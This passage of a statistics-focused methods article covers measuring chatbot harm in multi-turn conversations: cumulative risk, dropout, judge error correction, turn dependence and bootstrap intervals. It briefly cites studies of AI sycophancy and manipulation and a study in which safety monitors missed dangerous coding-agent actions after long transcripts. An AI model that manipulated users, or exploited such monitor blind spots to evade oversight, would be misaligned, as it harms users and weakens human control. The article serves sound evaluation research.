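| Cumulative risk at turn 10 | 8.9% | 6.5% |

By turn 10 the riskier model has the lower hazard, because it has already harmed most of its vulnerable users. Ranking the models by cumulative risk still gives the correct order. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* defends the use of hazards in analysis, but also advises researchers to convert them into probabilities much more routinely.

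Experiments can also lose participants before the outcome is known. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a randomised study of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, 21.3% of the 870 people who passed the first attention check did not finish. Dropout did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the p-value was 0.064, so this is weak reassurance. Even equal dropout rates could hide bias, since one version of the AI could drive away sceptics and another could drive away the same number of people who were easily persuaded. The researchers' better argument is that 199 of the 254 dropouts never talked to the AI (107 did not open the application and 92 opened it without having a conversation), so its replies can't have put them off.

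One way to deal with users leaving at different rates is to compare only those who would have stayed with either model. Suppose that, after random assignment, 30% of A's users and 60% of B's reach turn 20, and that anyone who would stay with A would also stay with B. Then half of B's remaining users would have stayed with either model. If 20% of B's remaining users had a harmful reply, the share within that half could be anything from 0% to 40%. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) discusses bounds of this kind, including their use in estimating how a job-training programme affected wages, which researchers can observe only for people who found work. Assuming that B keeps everyone whom A would keep is a strong assumption, because some users may prefer A. Critics have also pointed out that nobody can identify this group when choosing a model, so a result for it is hard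 to act on.

Janvin and colleagues propose a more practical target called separable effects. They imagine splitting a treatment into one component that affects the event and another that affects survival, so that a blood pressure drug, for example, could protect the heart without straining the kidneys. A chatbot's developer could sometimes build the split version. If B ends each reply with a question that keeps people talking, a third group of users could get B without those questions. The difference between the two versions of B would measure how much harm comes from the questions, and the difference between the modified B and A would be closer to a comparison of their answers alone. Removing the questions might also change what users disclose, and therefore how risky B's next answers are, so the developer would have to check that the hazards at the early turns stayed the same.

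## Judge errors, error bars and what to report

Equal turn limits, survival curves and random assignment all depend on the judge's labels, which are sometimes wrong. False alarms add up over a conversation just as harm does. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it flags 4.9% of harmless 5-turn conversations, 18.2% of 20-turn ones and 26.0% of 30-turn ones. With this judge, a model that never did any harm would score 18.2% at 20 turns, the same as the actual rate for Model B, which did harm in 1% of its replies.

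*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests a program that marks the user messages responsible for an unsafe outcome. In 587 harmless conversations, where it should have marked nothing, it marked 731 of 3,683 messages (19.8%). If those mistakes were independent and the conversations equally long, about 75% of the conversations would contain at least one. A separate detector, which gave one verdict per conversation, wrongly flagged 20.4% of them. Both tools were wrong in about a fifth of their decisions, but the first made an average of about six decisions per conversation.

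### Correcting a score for judge errors

The correction needs two numbers. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Together they determine the share of all replies that get a flag:

flagged rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

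true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Model A, 5 turns | Model B, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 2.00% | 1.00% |
| Flagged replies | 2.78% | 1.89% |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Conversations with a flagged reply | 13.1% | 31.7% |

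The formula recovers both per-turn rates exactly. For B, (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) is 1.00%. Without the correction, the judge's mistakes add 3.5 percentage points to A's per-conversation rate and 13.5 to B's.

The error rates must have the same unit as the score. If an evaluator corrects B's 31.7% of flagged conversations using the error rates for single replies, the result is 34.5%, even further from the true 18.2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) acknowledges a similar mismatch in its own estimate. Its judge caught about a fifth of the defects in agents that carry out transactions over several turns. If such a judge never raised a false alarm and found defects in 10% of cases, the true figure would be 50%. The paper offers this result only as an illustration, because the one-fifth is the share of kinds of defect caught, whereas the formula needs the share of defective turns caught.

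When harm is rare, even a very accurate judge can be wrong about many of its flags. In a check on 600 real mental-health chats, Stamatis and colleagues found that their judge flagged all six chats with a confirmed problem and cleared 99.16% of the other 594. The remaining five were false alarms, so only 6 of the judge's 11 flags were right.

Rare harm also makes the correction imprecise. Suppose people check 500 harmless replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged five. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.4% to 2.3%, and B's corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the sample of replies.

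### Error rates differ between models and lengths

A judge can have good overall accuracy and still distort a comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact size of the distortion. For each model, let

b = false-positive rate × (1 − true rate) − false-negative rate × true rate

where the false-negative rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge misses. The measured difference between two models is wrong by b for the first minus b for the second. In the table above b is 0.78 points for A and 0.89 for B, although the judge has the same error rates for both, because B has more harmless replies to flag by mistake.

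Crayton compared prompts. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then got one of several follow-ups. An automatic scorer marked whether they made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was a respectable 0.916. Yet it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable replies under one prompt and 7 of 21 under another. These samples are small, and a statistical test did not establish that the rates differed.

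A second check, on 300 matched cases, gave firmer evidence. The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up that expressed certainty than after a neutral one. A second rater put the gap at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Because that rater was also a language model, we can't assume its estimate is the correct one.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for judge errors can make estimates worse if the correction uses the same error rates for every model. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether their responses were correct. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

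| Method | Estimated advantage of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction identified the wrong model as the winner with high confidence. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by only 9 points for Gemma, against 38 for Qwen, and the formula divides by that difference. PPI++, a method that starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge to refine them, identified the right winner but overstated the gap. With a judge this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

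A judge's error rate can also change with conversation length. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), the accuracy of a classifier of medical questions fell from 95.5% at turn 1 to 48.5% at turn 4. An evaluator who measures a judge's errors on short chats and uses them to correct scores on long ones may therefore correct by the wrong amount, and the mistake will mainly affect the score of the model with longer conversations.

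To avoid this, evaluators can have people label a sample of each model's replies from several ranges, such as turns 1 to 5, 6 to 20 and 21 to 50. The sample has to represent the replies in each range. When Crayton audited mostly difficult cases, the same scorer's F1 was 0.669. Such an audit is good for finding failures, but its error rates don't apply to ordinary replies unless the evaluator reweights the sample to match how often each kind of reply normally occurs. Evaluators often need to add flagged replies, though, because 500 random replies with a 1% rate of harm contain only about five harmful ones.

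### Judging turns or whole conversations

A judge that reads the whole transcript and gives one verdict has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but it can overlook harm in a long text. In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Martin and Roger found that leading models missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times more often after a very long stretch of harmless activity. The actions were hardest to spot in the middle of the transcript, so the problem is not limited to late harm. These transcripts were far longer than almost any chat, so the factor of 2 to 30 should not be applied to a 20-turn conversation.

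A turn judge's false alarms therefore make long conversations look worse, while a transcript judge's misses make them look better. If a transcript judge caught 90% of A's harmful 5-turn conversations but only 45% of B's harmful 20-turn ones, A would score 8.6% and B 8.2%, and their order would reverse even with no false alarms.

In SIM-VAIL, average turn scores had a correlation of 0.87 with transcript scores. This is reassuring for conversations of up to ten turns, but a correlation does not show whether the two scores diverge as conversations get longer. In addition, both judges were Claude models, which may share blind spots.

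Weilnhammer and colleagues also compared their turn judge with 27 clinicians, who made 488 ratings. The correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the judge, and 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge was therefore about as good as a single clinician, but clinicians did not agree much about single turns. On whole conversations, agreement between the automated scores and one psychiatrist, an author of the paper, was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

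Changing the judge can also raise or lower scores. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on the ten-point scale. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that this was still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but that score came from the original judge. A fair comparison would need GPT-5 to test all nine chatbots.

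Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) ran into a more serious problem with turn labels in *DistressBench*, a benchmark of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Most of the multi-turn conversations have exactly three turns. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and a list of criteria for each case, such as whether the reply names a crisis line. Three clinicians then graded a sample of final replies against these criteria and rated the safety of 492 individual turns.

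Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.64 for the criteria on final replies but about 0.03 for the safety of individual turns, so Rein and colleagues withdrew their analysis of how safety changed from turn to turn.

Kappa can be near zero even when raters usually agree, because chance agreement is already high if nearly every item gets the same label. On whether a reply avoided moralising, the clinicians gave the same verdict 85.9% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.21. The questions also differed. Raters agree more easily on whether a reply names a crisis line than on whether it is "safe", so part of the gap may come from vague questions. Evaluators who need turn labels should probably ask about specific content.

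The scoring rule affected how the 25 models compared. *DistressBench* normally credits a model only for criteria that its final reply meets. Crediting criteria met at any turn raised the number met by 13.5% of the total, and some models gained more than others. The clinicians' labels matched the final-reply rule better, but the clinicians were told to grade the final reply, so this does not settle which rule is right.

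The length of each reply also matters, because a longer reply has more room to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote replies with a median of 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for reply length moved it from first place to seventh. This adjustment may overcorrect, because naming a crisis line or planning next steps takes words. Adjusting for conversation length has the same problem when a model prolongs conversations, since it also removes some of what the model did.

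A judge can combine both approaches by reading the conversation up to each turn and labelling the latest reply. This gives the judge the context that SIM-VAIL's turn judge lacked, and shows the evaluator when harm first occurred. Martin and Roger found that checking transcripts at several points helped catch dangerous actions. This requires more judging and creates more opportunities for false alarms, so the false-positive rate has to be low.

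### Why turns are not independent observations

A thousand turns from 50 conversations contain less information than a thousand turns from a thousand conversations. Turns in one conversation share a user and a topic, and each reply responds to what came before. Treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured the effect in 202 conversations with 11,639 pairs of user message and reply. Schessl calculated 66 measures for each turn, such as how far its content had moved from the previous turn's, and looked for associations with labels of manipulative behaviour. Treating the turns as independent gave 81 statistically significant associations, even after a standard correction for testing many at once. Correcting for dependence within conversations left 47, which is 42% fewer.

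One of those corrections replaces the number of turns with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

Here n is the number of turns and ρ is the correlation between a measure's value at one turn and its value at the next. In Schessl's worked case, 200 turns with ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to 200 × 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 22, independent turns. A correlation of 0.15 between the measure and a label has a p-value of 0.034 with 200 independent turns, which is significant by the usual standard, but 0.51 with 22.

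The loss in effective sample size depends heavily on the measure. Running totals had an average ρ of 0.928, which reduced 11,639 turns to the equivalent of about 435 independent ones. For the change in content from one turn to the next, ρ was 0.057 and the equivalent of 10,394 remained. Schessl predicts a ρ between 0.3 and 0.6 for classifiers that label each turn's safety, but did not measure it. At those values, 1,000 turns would be equivalent to between 250 and 540 independent ones.

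The formula assumes that dependence fades steadily from one turn to the next. It also leaves out lasting differences between conversations, such as when one user asks dangerous questions throughout and another never does, because Schessl calculated ρ within each conversation. The effective sample size can therefore still be too large for estimating a model's overall rate of harm.

Schessl also tested the associations on 50 held-out conversations. Of the associations that had survived the corrections, 57% reappeared, compared with 30% of the rest. That supports the corrections, although stronger associations are more likely both to survive and to reappear. The 42% figure is specific to this corpus, which comes from only five German-speaking users. Conversations by the same person also resemble each other, and five people are too few to show how much the results would vary among users.

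### Resampling whole conversations

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data and observing how much the result changes. For conversations, the evaluator draws whole transcripts, so that turns which belong together stay together:

1. From model A's N conversations, draw N at random, putting each back after drawing it. Some will appear twice and others not at all. Keep every turn of those drawn.
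2. Do the same for model B. If both models faced the same user profiles, draw profiles instead and take both models' conversations for each.
3. If the score includes a correction for judge errors, draw new error rates that fit the human-labelled sample.
4. Calculate each model's score and the difference between them.
5. Repeat at least 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

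Schessl uses 2,000 repetitions. The third step can follow *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review. Its judge had correctly classified 61 of 70 matching pairs of comments and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs, and each of 10,000 repetitions drew new error rates based on those counts.

Suppose a model produces 20 harmful replies in 100 conversations of 20 turns, a per-turn rate of 1%. Treating the 2,000 turns as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. But if all 20 replies came from two conversations, with ten in each, resampling whole conversations gives an interval of 0% to 2.5%.

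When users have several conversations each, the evaluator should resample users and keep all of each user's conversations. If a test finds no harm, every bootstrap sample will also contain none, which gives a misleading interval of zero width. Stamatis and colleagues use the "rule of three" in such cases, which sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of observations. For 100 harmless conversations, the upper limit is a harm rate of 3% per conversation.

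### What a report should state

Most of the problems with length become visible if a report includes the following:

1. The distribution of conversation lengths for each model, including the mean, the median and the longest conversations.
2. The turn limit and stopping rule, with the number of conversations that ended for each reason.
3. The scoring rule, including whether the evaluator pooled turns or averaged conversations.
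4. Per-turn and per-conversation rates, with the counts behind them.
5. Cumulative risk at fixed turns, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50.
6. The judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for each model and range of turns, with the size of the human-labelled sample.
7. Confidence intervals that treat conversations, or users, as the independent units.

Few reports include all of this, but readers can often calculate bounds from the figures given. The pooled per-turn rate times the mean number of turns is the average number of harmful replies per conversation, and the share of conversations with harm cannot exceed that average. With a rate of 1% and a mean of 20 turns, at most 20% of conversations contain harm, however the harmful replies are distributed. Conversely, if 18.2% of conversations contain harm and none exceeds 20 turns, at least 0.91% of replies are harmful.

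If a paper doesn't state its stopping rule, the counts may help. If harmful replies outnumber the conversations that contain them, at least some conversations continued after the first harmful reply. If the scoring rule is unclear, a reader can calculate the result under each plausible interpretation of the rule and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them.

Cumulative risk never falls as turns are added. If A's risk by turn 5 is higher than B's by turn 20, A's cumulative risk is higher than B's at every turn from 5 to 20, even if the hazards change between turns. This holds only if every conversation reached the stated turn or the evaluator properly accounted for those that did not. If B's figure is higher, as in the running example, the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which model is safer at equal length.

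When a report omits the judge's error rates, a reader can calculate the per-turn false-positive rate that would explain the whole result. If a share R of conversations is flagged and each has n turns, that rate is 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). For a score of 18.2% over 20 turns, it is 1%. Unless the judge's false-positive rate is clearly lower than this, the score is weak evidence that the model did any harm.

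Of the details a report may leave out, confidence intervals are the easiest to estimate roughly. For a per-conversation rate, the margin of error is at most about 1 divided by the square root of the number of conversations, which is 10 percentage points for 100 conversations and 5 for 400. If a few heavy users supplied most of the conversations, the margin is wider, and it is safer to calculate it from the number of users instead.
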